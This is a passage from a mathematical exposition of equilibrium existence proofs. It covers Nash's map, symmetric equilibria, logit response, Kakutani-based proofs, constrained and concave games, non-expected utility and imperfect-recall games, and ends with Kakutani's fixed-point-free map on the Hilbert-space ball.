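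Brouwer's theorem now supplies a fixed point, and it remains to show that this point is an equilibrium.

### Fixed points and equilibria

Every equilibrium is a fixed point of the map. In an equilibrium no switch improves any player's payoff, so every gain is zero and the formula reduces to x′(a) = x(a).

For the other direction, suppose that the map leaves a profile unchanged. Then for every player and every pure strategy a,

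x(a) = (x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G).

Multiplying out and cancelling x(a) gives

x(a) · G = g(a).

To show that G = 0, we need a strategy that the player uses and whose gain is zero. An unused strategy doesn't help, because x(a) = 0 implies that g(a) = 0 but does not determine G.

At least one strategy in use has zero gain. The current payoff U is the average of the payoffs U(a), weighted by the probabilities x(a), so the strategies in use cannot all have payoffs above U. Hence some strategy b with x(b) > 0 has U(b) ≤ U, and its gain is zero. Nash takes the "least profitable" of the strategies in use. At a fixed point, x(a) · G equals the gain from a, where G is the sum of the gains. For b this gives x(b) · G = 0, and since x(b) is positive, G must be 0. Gains are never negative, so each of them is zero. No pure strategy improves the player's payoff, and therefore no mixed strategy does. The same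 holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

Etessami (2026) also explains this step in detail in *Lecture 3*, and it is the step most worth checking with numbers. Suppose a player has three strategies with payoffs 10, 5 and 0 and plays them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The player's current expected payoff is 1 + 3 + 0 = 4.

| Payoff | Probability | Gain | New probability |
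|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1/8 = 0.7625 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6/8 = 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3/8 = 0.0375 |

The strategy with payoff 0 gets nothing added to its probability, and dividing by 8 lowers that probability. The same happens to any strategy in use that has no gain while another of the player's strategies has one, so such a profile cannot be a fixed point.

The argument does not use the strategies that have gains, because their shares may rise, fall or stay level. For example, the strategy with payoff 5 beats the average of 4, but its share falls from 0.6 to 0.2 because the strategy with payoff 10 gains much more. Jiang and Leyton-Brown describe the map as giving more probability to better responses, which is true of the numerators but not always of the final shares.

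Shapiro (2013), in *Equilibrium in Non-Cooperative Games*, applies the same argument to one player at a time, holding the others' strategies fixed. This gives a slightly stronger result, that the map leaves a player's strategy unchanged exactly when it is a best response. At heads–heads in matching pennies, for example, the first player is winning and stays at heads. The second player would gain 2 by switching to tails, so the map lowers their probability of heads from 1 to 1/3.

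### Symmetric equilibria from a smaller set

Existence proofs often use the largest natural set, but a smaller set can give a stronger result. For example, Nash's second theorem uses the same map on a smaller set to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries.

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of the pure strategies that sends all of one player's strategies to strategies of a single player, and under which each player's payoff equals the corresponding player's payoff after the relabelling. The simplest case is a two-player game that looks the same to both players, where the symmetry swaps them. A profile is symmetric if no symmetry of the game changes it. In the two-player case, this means both players use the same mixed strategy.

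To apply Brouwer's theorem to the symmetric profiles alone, we check the conditions again.

- The set is not empty, because it contains the profile in which every player gives all their pure strategies equal probability.
- It is compact and convex. Being symmetric means that certain probabilities are equal to each other, and such equations still hold for averages and limits.
- Nash's map sends the set to itself. The formula uses only payoffs and probabilities and ignores the names of players and strategies, so relabelling before the map has the same effect as relabelling after it. If relabelling does not change a profile, it does not change the profile's image either.

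The map therefore has a symmetric fixed point. Since the gains still cover every pure strategy of every player, this point is an equilibrium, and no player can gain by deviating, even in a way that breaks the symmetry.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give payoffs for the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets −10. Let both drivers swerve with the same probability x, so that the symmetric profiles form the interval [0, 1]. At x = 0, a driver would gain 9 by swerving alone, so the map sends 0 to 9/10. At x = 1, a driver would gain 1 by driving on alone, so the map sends 1 to 1/2. The graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so the intermediate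 value theorem is enough to prove that a fixed point exists. The fixed point is x = 0.9, where swerving and driving on both have an expected payoff of −0.1. The game also has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, but these are not symmetric.

In biology the symmetric equilibrium is often the one that matters, because two animals from the same population have no separate roles. In Etessami's example, hawks fight and doves give way. Two hawks get −15 each, two doves get 25 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 50 and the dove gets 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, 5/8 of the population are hawks.

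Matching pennies has a symmetry in Nash's sense, even though one player wants the coins to match and the other does not. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as a cycle that takes the first player's heads to the second player's heads, then to the first player's tails, then to the second player's tails, and back to the first player's heads. A symmetric profile must give all four strategies the same probability, so the only one has both players mixing (1/2, 1/2). The map sends the set of symmetric profiles to itself, so this single point is fixed, and we have found the equilibrium without solving for it.

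Symmetric equilibria can be worse than other equilibria. In another of their games, two players each name a colour. Each gets 12 if both name yellow, both name blue or both name green, 10 if both name red, and nothing if they differ. Because yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, a symmetric profile gives them equal probability. Mixing evenly among the three is a symmetric equilibrium worth only 4 to each player, and both naming red is one worth 10, but no symmetric profile reaches the 12 that each player gets when both name yellow.

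Not every smaller set works. In matching pennies, the profiles in which both players choose heads with probability at least 0.75 form a compact, convex set. But the map sends (0.75, 0.75) to (0.8, 3/7), which is outside the set, and the set contains no equilibrium.

### The best response with a penalty for moving

Nash's map is not the only continuous one that works. Geanakoplos (2003), in *Nash and Walras equilibrium via Brouwer*, avoids Kakutani's theorem both for games and for markets, where a Walras equilibrium is a set of prices that balances supply and demand. The idea is to replace optimisation with "satisficing improvement", which means looking for something better and not necessarily the best. The lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* use a version of this argument for games with two players. Each player, now at the mixed strategy x, moves to the mixed strategy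 t that maximises

U(t) − |t − x|²,

where U(t) is the expected payoff from switching to t, and |t − x|² is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities.

The penalty removes the ties. Since U(t) is the average of the payoffs U(a) with weights t(a), completing the square shows that the best t is the point of the simplex nearest to the point with coordinates x(a) + U(a)/2. The nearest point of a compact, convex set is unique and varies continuously, a fact already used to extend Brouwer's theorem to such sets. In matching pennies, the new probabilities of heads are p + q − 1/2 and q − p + 1/2, with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The profile (0.75, 0.75) goes to (1, 0.5), and (0.5, 0.5) is a fixed point.

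The fixed points are again exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium, staying put gives each player the highest payoff and no penalty, so no one moves. If the profile is not an equilibrium, some player can gain an amount d > 0 by switching from strategy x to some strategy t. Moving only a fraction ε of the way gains εd and incurs a penalty of ε²|t − x|². For small ε the gain is larger than the penalty, so x is not the maximiser and the player moves. At heads–heads in matching pennies, the second player gains 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.02 by moving a tenth of the way to tails.

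This proof is shorter than Nash's and does not require listing the pure strategies, so it is the better starting point if a player chooses from a continuous range. Becker and Chakrabarti (2005), in *Satisficing behavior, Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem and Nash Equilibrium*, likewise use continuous better-response maps for both finite games and games with a continuum of strategies. The advantage of Nash's map is its explicit formula, which needs only the payoff table.

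*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) proves existence without constructing a self-map. It uses a theorem of the same form as the Hartman–Stampacchia theorem, which gives a point y in C with f(y) · (c − y) ≤ 0 for every c in C. Here C is the set of mixed-strategy profiles, and f(y) lists the payoff of every pure strategy of every player against y. If c differs from y only in one player's strategy, the inequality means that this player does not gain by switching to their strategy in c. So y is an equilibrium. However, the proof of the theorem itself applies Brouwer's theorem to a self-map.

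### The logit response

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, studied players who make mistakes, with costly mistakes less likely than cheap ones. In the logit version, a player chooses the pure strategy a with probability

exp(λU(a)) / (the sum of exp(λU(b)) over all the player's pure strategies b).

The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 all strategies are equally likely, and as λ grows the probability concentrates on the best ones. A fixed point of this map, called a quantal response equilibrium, is a profile in which each player's choices are the noisy response to the other players' noisy choices.

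The conditions of Brouwer's theorem are easy to check because exponentials are continuous and positive. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain that a simpler rule, which makes each probability proportional to the payoff itself, needs positive payoffs. In matching pennies with q = 0.75, the first player's payoffs are 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. These sum to zero, so the simpler rule would divide by zero.

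The fixed points are usually not Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, confessing is better than denying by exactly 1 whatever the other suspect does. The logit response therefore gives confessing probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ)), which is 0.73 for λ = 1 and 0.993 for λ = 5. Every strategy has positive probability at any finite λ, so a profile such as confess–confess cannot be a fixed point.

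Bland and Turocy (2024) note in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that the logit response is also exactly what a player chooses if they enjoy randomising, with a reward proportional to the entropy of the mixed strategy (a measure of how evenly it spreads the probabilities). This reward is still present at a fixed point and shifts it away from the equilibrium, whereas the penalty for moving is zero for a player who stays put and so does not disturb an equilibrium.

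The pull weakens as λ grows. With m pure strategies, entropy lies between 0 and ln m, so at a logit fixed point no player can gain more than (ln m)/λ by changing strategy alone. The fixed point is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount epsilon this way.

The amount tends to zero as λ grows, which gives another proof of Nash's theorem. For each λ = 1, 2, 3, ..., take a fixed point of the logit map. The set of profiles is compact, so some subsequence converges to a profile s. Suppose that at s a strategy a is worse than another strategy b of the same player by d > 0. Because payoffs are continuous, a is worse than b by at least d/2 far enough along the subsequence. The probability of a is then at most exp(−λd/2) times that of b, so it tends to zero. Therefore s gives positive probability only to best responses, and it is an equilibrium.

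Not every equilibrium is such a limit. In one of Nash's examples, two players each get 1 if both choose their first strategy, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second strategy is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone, so it is a fixed point of Nash's map. But the first strategy is never worse than the second, so the logit response gives it a probability of at least 1/2 for every λ. The limit must therefore be the equilibrium in which both choose the first.

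| Map | Where (0.75, 0.75) goes in matching pennies | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | (1, 0) | equilibria, but the map jumps |
| Nash's map | (0.8, 3/7) | exactly the equilibria |
| Best response with a penalty for moving | (1, 0.5) | exactly the equilibria |
| Logit response, λ = 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | near-equilibria when λ is large |

The logit response is an indirect way to prove only that an equilibrium exists, because it needs a limit as well as Brouwer's theorem. It is more useful for describing behaviour. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted it to data from a variety of experiments, and Bland and Turocy point out that giving every strategy a positive probability helps in practice, because no choice a subject makes is then impossible under the model. Under a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, even a single deviation in the data has probability zero.

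## Games with Kakutani's theorem

Nash's first existence proof, published in 1950, is less than a page long. It applies Kakutani's theorem to the best-response correspondence B, whose fixed points are the equilibria by definition. The proof therefore only has to check that B satisfies the theorem's conditions, and it needs no argument about gains like the one in the 1951 paper.

### The four checks

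1. The set of profiles is compact and convex, because it is a product of simplices.
2. Every profile has a best response. Each player has finitely many pure strategies, so one of them gives the highest payoff, and no mixture can do better.
3. Mixtures of best responses are best responses. If the strategies s and t both give a player the highest possible payoff M, then playing s with probability λ and t with probability 1 − λ gives λM + (1 − λ)M = M. This holds for each player separately, so the set B(P) is convex for every profile P.
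4. The graph of B is closed. Suppose that P_n tends to P, Q_n tends to Q, and each Q_n is in B(P_n). Take one player and any alternative strategy t. Write u(Q_n, P_n) for this player's payoff from using their part of Q_n while the others play P_n. Then u(Q_n, P_n) ≥ u(t, P_n) for every n. Payoffs are continuous, so u(Q, P) ≥ u(t, P) in the limit. This holds for every t and every player, so Q is in B(P).

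Nash covered the third and fourth checks in one sentence each and, like Kakutani, did not state the second. The fourth check compares Q_n with the same alternative t at every step, which is valid here because a player in a finite game can use t whatever the others do.

In matching pennies, the four checks guarantee that the players' best-response graphs meet. The graphs lie in a square where q, the second player's probability of heads, runs from left to right and p, the first player's, runs from bottom to top. The first player's best responses follow the path already described, along the bottom, up the middle and along the top. The second player's best responses run from the bottom right corner halfway up the right edge, across to the left edge, and up to the top left corner. The two paths cross only at the centre, p = q = 1/2.

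In the game where two people each insist on their own choice of outing or accept the other's, the graphs cross three times, once for each equilibrium, and the payoffs differ among the three. Nash pointed out that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

Some accounts reverse the two proofs, saying that the 1950 note uses Brouwer's theorem and the 1951 paper uses Kakutani's. But in the note, Nash cites Kakutani's paper and thanks David Gale for suggesting the theorem "to simplify the proof", which implies that Nash already had a longer one. The economist Gérard Debreu (1975) also credits the 1950 note with the first use of Kakutani's theorem on a problem of social equilibrium.

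### Choosing from a continuous range

The same proof works for strategies that are not probabilities. Each player can choose an action, such as a price or a quantity, from a set in finite-dimensional space, as long as suitable assumptions ensure that each of the four checks holds.

| Check | Finite game | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| The set is compact and convex | Profiles form a product of simplices | Each player's set of actions is compact and convex |
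| A best response exists | There are finitely many pure strategies | The payoff is continuous and the set is compact |
| The best responses form a convex set | Payoffs are linear in the player's own probabilities | The payoff is quasiconcave in the player's own action |
| The graph is closed | Payoffs are continuous | Payoffs are continuous in all actions together |

A payoff is quasiconcave if, for every amount, the actions that give the player at least that amount form a convex set. The best responses are the actions that give at least the maximum, so they form a convex set. Concavity is a stronger property, which requires that the average of two actions always give at least the average of their payoffs. On the interval [0, 1], for example, the payoff x² is quasiconcave because it is increasing, but it is not concave.

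Debreu proved an existence theorem for games with quasiconcave payoffs in 1952. Rosen assumed concave payoffs in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) and called such games concave games. Finite games are a special case because each player's payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in that player's own probabilities.

Suppose two firms choose outputs x and y between 0 and 1/2, and the market price is 1 − x − y. The first firm earns x(1 − x − y), which for fixed y is a parabola in x that opens downwards. The same holds for the second firm by symmetry, so the game is concave and an equilibrium exists. The firms' best responses are x = (1 − y)/2 and y = (1 − x)/2, which give the equilibrium x = y = 1/3.

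In another concave game, each of n citizens decides how to spend 1/n of a public budget. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) studies this game, in which each strategy set is a simplex whose points are divisions of money instead of lotteries. Suppose there are two citizens and two projects, A and B. The first citizen wants the whole budget split evenly, the second wants all of it to go to A, and each one's loss is the distance between the outcome and their ideal. If both divide their halves according to their ideals, A gets three quarters of the budget. The first citizen would then rather put their whole half into B, and in the resulting equilibrium the budget is split evenly.

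Concavity is easy to see in these examples, but not in general. In *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding whether a game is concave is NP-hard when payoffs are polynomials of degree three or more in a player's own action, so no fast method works for all such games unless P = NP. They therefore give a series of increasingly powerful tests that try to write the payoff's downward curvature as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Each test takes polynomial time, and almost every concave game eventually passes one.

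Rosen also gave a condition for uniqueness. Let v(x) list the slope of each player's payoff in their own action at the profile x. The condition is that

(v(x) − v(x′)) · (x − x′) < 0

for any two different profiles x and x′. Suppose both were equilibria. No player at x could gain by moving towards their part of x′, so v(x) · (x′ − x) ≤ 0, and in the same way v(x′) · (x − x′) ≤ 0. Adding the two gives (v(x) − v(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ 0, which contradicts the condition. For the two firms, let a and b be the differences between the profiles in x and y. The left-hand side of the condition is then −(a² + b² + (a + b)²), so 1/3 each is the only equilibrium. If instead both players have the payoff −(x − y)², the left-hand side is −2(a − b)². This is zero whenever a = b, and indeed every profile with x = y is an equilibrium.

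### Best responses with a gap

Two players each choose a number in [0, 1]. Player 1 chooses x to maximise (x − y)², so wants to be as far from y as possible. Player 2 chooses y to maximise −(x − y)², so wants to match x. The action sets are compact and convex, the payoffs are continuous and every action has a best response, but player 1's payoff is not quasiconcave in x. Player 1's best response is x = 1 when y is below 1/2 and x = 0 when y is above it. At y = 1/2 the only best responses are 0 and 1. This best-response correspondence is the one with non-convex values in the table of dropped conditions.

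Player 2's best response is always y = x, so x must be a best response to itself in any equilibrium. Only 0 and 1 are ever best responses for player 1, but the best response to 0 is 1 and the best response to 1 is 0, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Filling in the gap in player 1's best responses at y = 1/2 creates a fixed point at x = y = 1/2, but this is not an equilibrium because player 1 gets 0 there, the lowest payoff player 1 can get.

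The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If player 1 chooses 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, player 2's expected payoff is −(y² + (1 − y)²)/2, which is highest only at y = 1/2, so player 2 has no reason to mix. Against y = 1/2, both 0 and 1 give player 1 the maximum of 1/4, so any mixture of the two is a best response. The convexity condition that failed without mixing now holds because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, as they are in a finite game. However, a proof for mixtures over an interval of actions needs a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions.

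### Choices limited by the other players

In many problems, one player's action limits what another may do. An equilibrium is then a profile in which each player's action is the best of those the others' actions allow. With such limits, an equilibrium may not exist even if every payoff is concave.

Let x and y again lie in [0, 1]. Player 1 maximises x subject to xy = 0, and player 2 maximises −(y − x)². Player 1 chooses x = 1 if y = 0, but must choose x = 0 if y > 0. Player 2 always chooses y = x, so x = y in any equilibrium. But if x = y = 0, player 1 would switch to x = 1, and if x = y > 0, player 1 violates the constraint. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

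The first three checks succeed because player 1's allowed set is always non-empty, compact and convex, and the payoff is linear. The fourth fails because the graph is not closed. For y = 1/n the best response is x = 0, but at the limit y = 0 it is x = 1. The argument for finite games fails for the alternative t = 1, which is allowed at y = 0 but not at any y = 1/n, so there is no inequality along the sequence whose limit we can take.

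The missing condition is lower hemicontinuity of the allowed set. It requires that whenever y_n tends to y and t is allowed at y, there are choices t_n, each allowed at y_n, that tend to t. Then u(x_n, y_n) ≥ u(t_n, y_n) for every n, and taking the limit gives u(x, y) ≥ u(t, y).

The limit x must also be allowed at y, which upper hemicontinuity ensures. Suppose player 1 may choose any x when y is above 0 but only x = 0 when y = 0, and player 2 wants y = 1 − x. If y is above 0, player 1 picks 1 and player 2 answers with 0. If y = 0, player 1 must pick 0 and player 2 answers with 1. Again there is no equilibrium.

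Claude Berge's maximum theorem combines the two conditions:

> Let the payoff u(x, y) be continuous, and let the set C(y) of allowed choices be non-empty and compact for every y and both upper and lower hemicontinuous in y. Then the highest payoff available at y is a continuous function of y. The set of best choices at y is non-empty and compact, and the correspondence that assigns this set to y has a closed graph.

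The second and fourth checks follow from the theorem. For the third, C(y) must be convex and u must be quasiconcave in x. In the game with xy = 0, player 1's highest available payoff is not continuous, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when y reaches 0.

Relaxing the rule slightly gives that game an equilibrium. If player 1 only has to keep xy at or below 0.01, the largest allowed x is the smaller of 0.01/y and 1. This limit varies continuously with y, and x = y = 0.1 is an equilibrium. With a general bound δ in place of 0.01, the equilibrium is x = y = √δ. As δ shrinks to 0, these equilibria tend to (0, 0), which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

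The same difficulty arises in markets. Debreu and Arrow (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, treated a market as an "abstract economy", a generalisation of a game that lets a consumer's available choices depend on prices. Suppose a consumer owns one loaf of bread and nothing else. If bread has a positive price, the consumer can afford at most one loaf, but if bread is free, the consumer can take any number. The affordable set jumps at a price of zero, just as player 1's allowed set did at y = 0. A common remedy is to assume that every consumer owns something of value whatever the prices are.

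Debreu's theorem of 1952 also requires that each player always has some allowed action, whatever the others do. In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) show by example that this requirement cannot simply be dropped. Two players choose numbers in [0, 1], and each wants their own number to be as small as possible. Player 1's rule is that player 2's number must be at least 1/2, and player 2's rule is that player 1's number must be at least 1/2. An equilibrium must satisfy both rules, so both numbers must be at least 1/2. But each player can then lower their own number to 0 without breaking their own rule, so there is no equilibrium, even though all the payoffs and constraints are linear.

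### Constraints that all players share

The requirement becomes unnecessary if all players face the same constraints and the set C of allowed profiles is compact and convex. This is the case that Rosen's theorem covers. For concave payoffs, one can apply Kakutani's theorem to C itself. Send each profile x to the profiles z in C that maximise

u₁(z₁, the others at x) + u₂(z₂, the others at x) + ...

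The set C does not change with x, so its hemicontinuity need not be checked. The sum is concave in z, so its maximisers form a convex set. If x is a fixed point, then z = x maximises the sum over C. No player can then gain by an allowed change of their own action, because that change alone would raise the sum, so x is an equilibrium.

This argument needs concave payoffs, because a sum of quasiconcave functions may not be quasiconcave. Let two players have the payoffs x² and y² and share the constraint x + y ≤ 1. The sum x² + y² is highest at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and lower at every point between them, so the maximisers do not form a convex set. (The game still has equilibria, since any x and y that add up to 1 will do.)

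Even simple rules can make C non-convex. If x and y lie in [0, 1] and xy must not exceed 0.15, then (1, 0.15) and (0.15, 1) are allowed, but their midpoint is not. In a result first posted in 2025, Jordan and Kamgarpour replace convexity with contractibility. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to one of its points without leaving itself. A disc, a crescent and a star are contractible, and a circle is not. The theorem states the constraints in the form c(x) ≥ α and has four conditions:

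- Each player's own set of actions is compact and convex, and payoffs and constraint functions are continuous.
- Every payoff and every constraint function is concave in each player's own action when the others' actions stay fixed.
- At least one profile satisfies all the constraints.
- At every allowed profile, each player can change their own action in a direction that raises, at first order, every constraint function that is exactly at its limit.

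The last condition stops the allowed sets from jumping. It fails for the constraint (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) ≥ 0, which allows two squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2). At that point, neither player can raise the constraint function by slightly changing their own strategy. The allowed set for y jumps there, because y can be at most 1/2 when x is just below 1/2, but any y is allowed when x = 1/2.

The proof first shows that each connected piece of C is contractible. It moves each player's action in turn to the centre of that player's allowed set, until the whole piece has shrunk to a point. These moves stay inside C because the second condition makes each player's allowed set convex. The proof then subtracts from each player's payoff a small multiple of the squared length of that player's action, which makes best responses unique and, by Berge's theorem, continuous.

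Players have to respond one after another, because simultaneous responses can leave the feasible set C. Suppose xy must not exceed 0.15 and both players prefer larger values. Starting from x = y = 0.1, either player can move to 1 alone, but if both do, the product is 1. The composed map has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium of the modified game, and letting the subtracted term shrink to zero gives an equilibrium of the original game. The argument applies to each connected piece of C separately, so each piece contains an equilibrium. For example, if (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) must lie between two small positive numbers, C consists of two curved pieces, so there are at least two equilibria for any concave payoffs.

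The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem for compact, contractible sets that is false as Jordan and Kamgarpour state it. Knill's cone, described earlier, is a counterexample, because it is star-shaped and therefore contractible. The theorem also needs the set to be contractible locally, near each of its points, and they wrongly state in their appendix that every set in Euclidean space has this property.

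The fourth condition also needs a stricter reading, in which the direction must lead to actions available to the player. Suppose player 1 chooses s and t and player 2 chooses r and y, all in [0, 1], with the constraint −s − r − ty ≥ 0. The condition holds as stated because lowering s or r would loosen the constraint. But s and r are already 0 at every allowed profile, so neither can be lowered. The constraint then reduces to ty = 0, and the allowed set for t jumps from {0} when y > 0 to [0, 1] when y = 0. If the direction must stay within the player's own set and the constraint functions have continuous derivatives, C looks like the region above a graph near each boundary point. This rules out the jumps and supplies the missing local property, so the result appears sound in this slightly narrower form.

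### Players who dislike mixing

The third check for finite games relies on expected payoffs, which are linear in a player's probabilities. This linearity comes from an axiom about preferences called independence. If you prefer lottery A to lottery B, independence requires that you also prefer a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of a lottery C to a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C, and likewise for other percentages. In experiments, people often violate this axiom. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) cites an experiment in which 45% of the observations were inconsistent with linear preferences. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking to randomise between two options, and 41% with disliking it.

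An equilibrium still exists when players like mixing, because such preferences are quasiconcave. A player who strictly dislikes mixing finds a mixture of two equally good but different lotteries worse than either. In Crawford's example, a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, the second player pays the first a if both choose their first strategy, b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If a and b are positive and different, and at least one player strictly dislikes mixing, the game has no Nash equilibrium.

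To see the gap in the best responses, let a = 2 and b = 1, and let A and B be the first player's probabilities of winning 2 and 1. Suppose the first player maximises 2A + B + (A² + B²)/2. The first two terms are the expected winnings, and the last term makes the player dislike mixing. If the second player chooses their first strategy with probability 3/8, each of the first player's pure strategies is worth about 0.82, but mixing them equally is worth about 0.75. The only best responses are therefore the two pure strategies. If the first player uses either one, the second player responds with the pure strategy that beats it, and the first player then wants to switch.

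If a = b, the profile in which both players mix equally is still an equilibrium. Each player's two options then lead to the same lottery, a 50% chance of the same amount, so mixing them changes nothing. If a and b differ at all, the profile is no longer an equilibrium. Crawford calls this "somewhat startling" and, drawing on a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, expects games with such an equilibrium to be extremely rare.

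Crawford's solution interprets the probabilities as beliefs, so no player has to randomise. In an "equilibrium in beliefs", each player's belief about the other's choice gives positive probability only to best responses. In the example, if the second player maximises expected money, they believe that the first player chooses their first strategy with probability 1/3. The first player believes that the second chooses theirs with probability 3/8, and picks one of the two pure strategies. Every finite game with continuous preferences has such an equilibrium. The proof replaces the set of best responses with all averages of its points, which restores the third check. In the game of matching and avoiding, filling in the gap produced an action that player 1 would never choose. Here the filled-in point describes another player's uncertainty, so it does not have to be a best response.

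A player can dislike risk without disliking mixing. In *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making*, Slumbers, Evans and colleagues (2024) subtract from a player's expected reward a penalty for results below a threshold. The penalty is quadratic in the player's own probabilities, with coefficients that measure how far the actions fall below the threshold, individually and in pairs. If the penalty is convex, the payoff is concave, so the best responses form a convex set and Kakutani's theorem applies. The original coefficients do not guarantee convexity, so Slumbers and colleagues replace them where necessary with the nearest ones that do, and their existence proof covers the adjusted penalty.

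A player may also care how a lottery is carried out, for example whether it takes two coin tosses or a single one with the same final probabilities. Dekel, Safra and Segal's *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (1991) gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist when players have such preferences.

### Players who forget their own moves

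In a game with several moves, a player can randomise once before the game to choose a complete plan, which is called a mixed strategy, or randomise separately at each decision, which is called a behaviour strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two kinds of strategy can produce the same results when players have perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have known and done. Nash's theorem therefore also guarantees an equilibrium in behaviour strategies in such games.

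Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, found a finite game without perfect recall that has no such equilibrium. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, present it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The shooter gets 3 if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives to the other side, and −1 otherwise. The goalkeeper's payoff is the negative of the shooter's.

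Let a and b be the probabilities that the shooter picks left the first and the second time, and q the probability that the goalkeeper dives left. The shooter scores with probability

ab(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − b)q.

If q is below 1/2, the shooter's best response is to pick left both times, but then the goalkeeper should always dive left. If q is above 1/2, the same argument applies with right in place of left. If q = 1/2, picking left twice and picking right twice are both best, with an expected payoff of 1, and every other behaviour strategy is worse. At a = b = 1/2, for example, the shooter's two choices differ half the time and the expected payoff is 0. But if the shooter always picks the same side, the goalkeeper does better by always diving to that side than by playing q = 1/2, so the game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

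The strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are continuous and best responses exist, so again only the third check fails. The payoff is linear in a and in b separately, but the product ab keeps it from being quasiconcave in the two together. With behaviour strategies, the shooter can guarantee at most 0, while the goalkeeper can hold the shooter to 1 but no lower. A two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium only if these two numbers are equal, so this game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

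If one coin toss decides both choices, the shooter picks left twice or right twice with equal probability, and this is an equilibrium with q = 1/2. But the shooter would have to remember the toss. This is a practical problem when the "player" is a team whose members cannot communicate during the game, one of the situations that Tewolde and colleagues model this way. Designers of strong poker programs have also deliberately made them forget unimportant details to save computation.

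A game can still have an equilibrium when a player forgets. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) describes a driver who may pass two junctions and cannot tell them apart. Turning left twice gives 1, left and then right gives 4, and right at the first junction gives 0. If the driver turns left with probability x each time, the expected payoff is x² + 4x(1 − x), which is concave and highest at x = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Randomizing separately at each junction is better than any mixed strategy, because a mixed strategy picks among fixed plans, which do the same at both junctions and give at most 1.

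We can also guarantee existence by weakening the definition of an equilibrium. If we treat the shooter's two decisions as belonging to two separate players with the same payoff, the shoot-out becomes a finite game with three players, and Nash's theorem applies. The profile a = b = q = 1/2 is an equilibrium of this game, since neither of the two players representing the shooter can gain by changing alone. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) develop this "multiselves" idea into four kinds of equilibrium in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* and prove that every finite game has at least one of each. The drawback is that a player may be stuck with a plan that they would gladly change as a whole.

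Under the original definition, whether an equilibrium exists has to be determined separately for each game. Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies is computationally hard in general. Zheng and colleagues give a method that either converges to such an equilibrium or certifies that none exists. Like the concavity tests of Leon and colleagues, it is based on sums of squares.

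## Infinitely many strategies and payoffs that jump

In a finite game, a mixed strategy is a finite list of probabilities. A player who can choose any number in [0, 1] has infinitely many pure strategies, none of which is a weighted sum of others. The mixed strategies therefore lie in an infinite-dimensional space, where a closed and bounded set need not be compact.

So far we have used compactness to extract convergent subsequences, so in infinite dimensions we call a set compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. Take the space of infinite sequences x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) whose squares have a finite sum, and let |x| be the square root of that sum. The unit ball, the set of all x with |x| ≤ 1, is closed, bounded and convex. It contains (1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, ...) and so on. Any two of these points are √2 apart, so no subsequence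 of them converges, and the ball is not compact.

### A ball on which Brouwer's theorem fails

Kakutani (1943), in *Topological Properties of the Unit Sphere of a Hilbert Space*, gave a continuous map from this ball to itself that has no fixed point:

T(x) = (√(1 − |x|²), x₁, x₂, x₃, ...).

The map shifts every coordinate one place to the right and fills the first place with a number that makes the length exactly 1, since |T(x)|² = 1 − |x|² + |x|² = 1. Suppose T(x) = x. Then |x| = 1, so the first coordinate of T(x) is 0, and x₁ = 0. The second coordinate of T(x) is x₁, so x₂ = 0, and in the same way every other coordinate is 0. Then |x| = 0, which contradicts |x| = 1.

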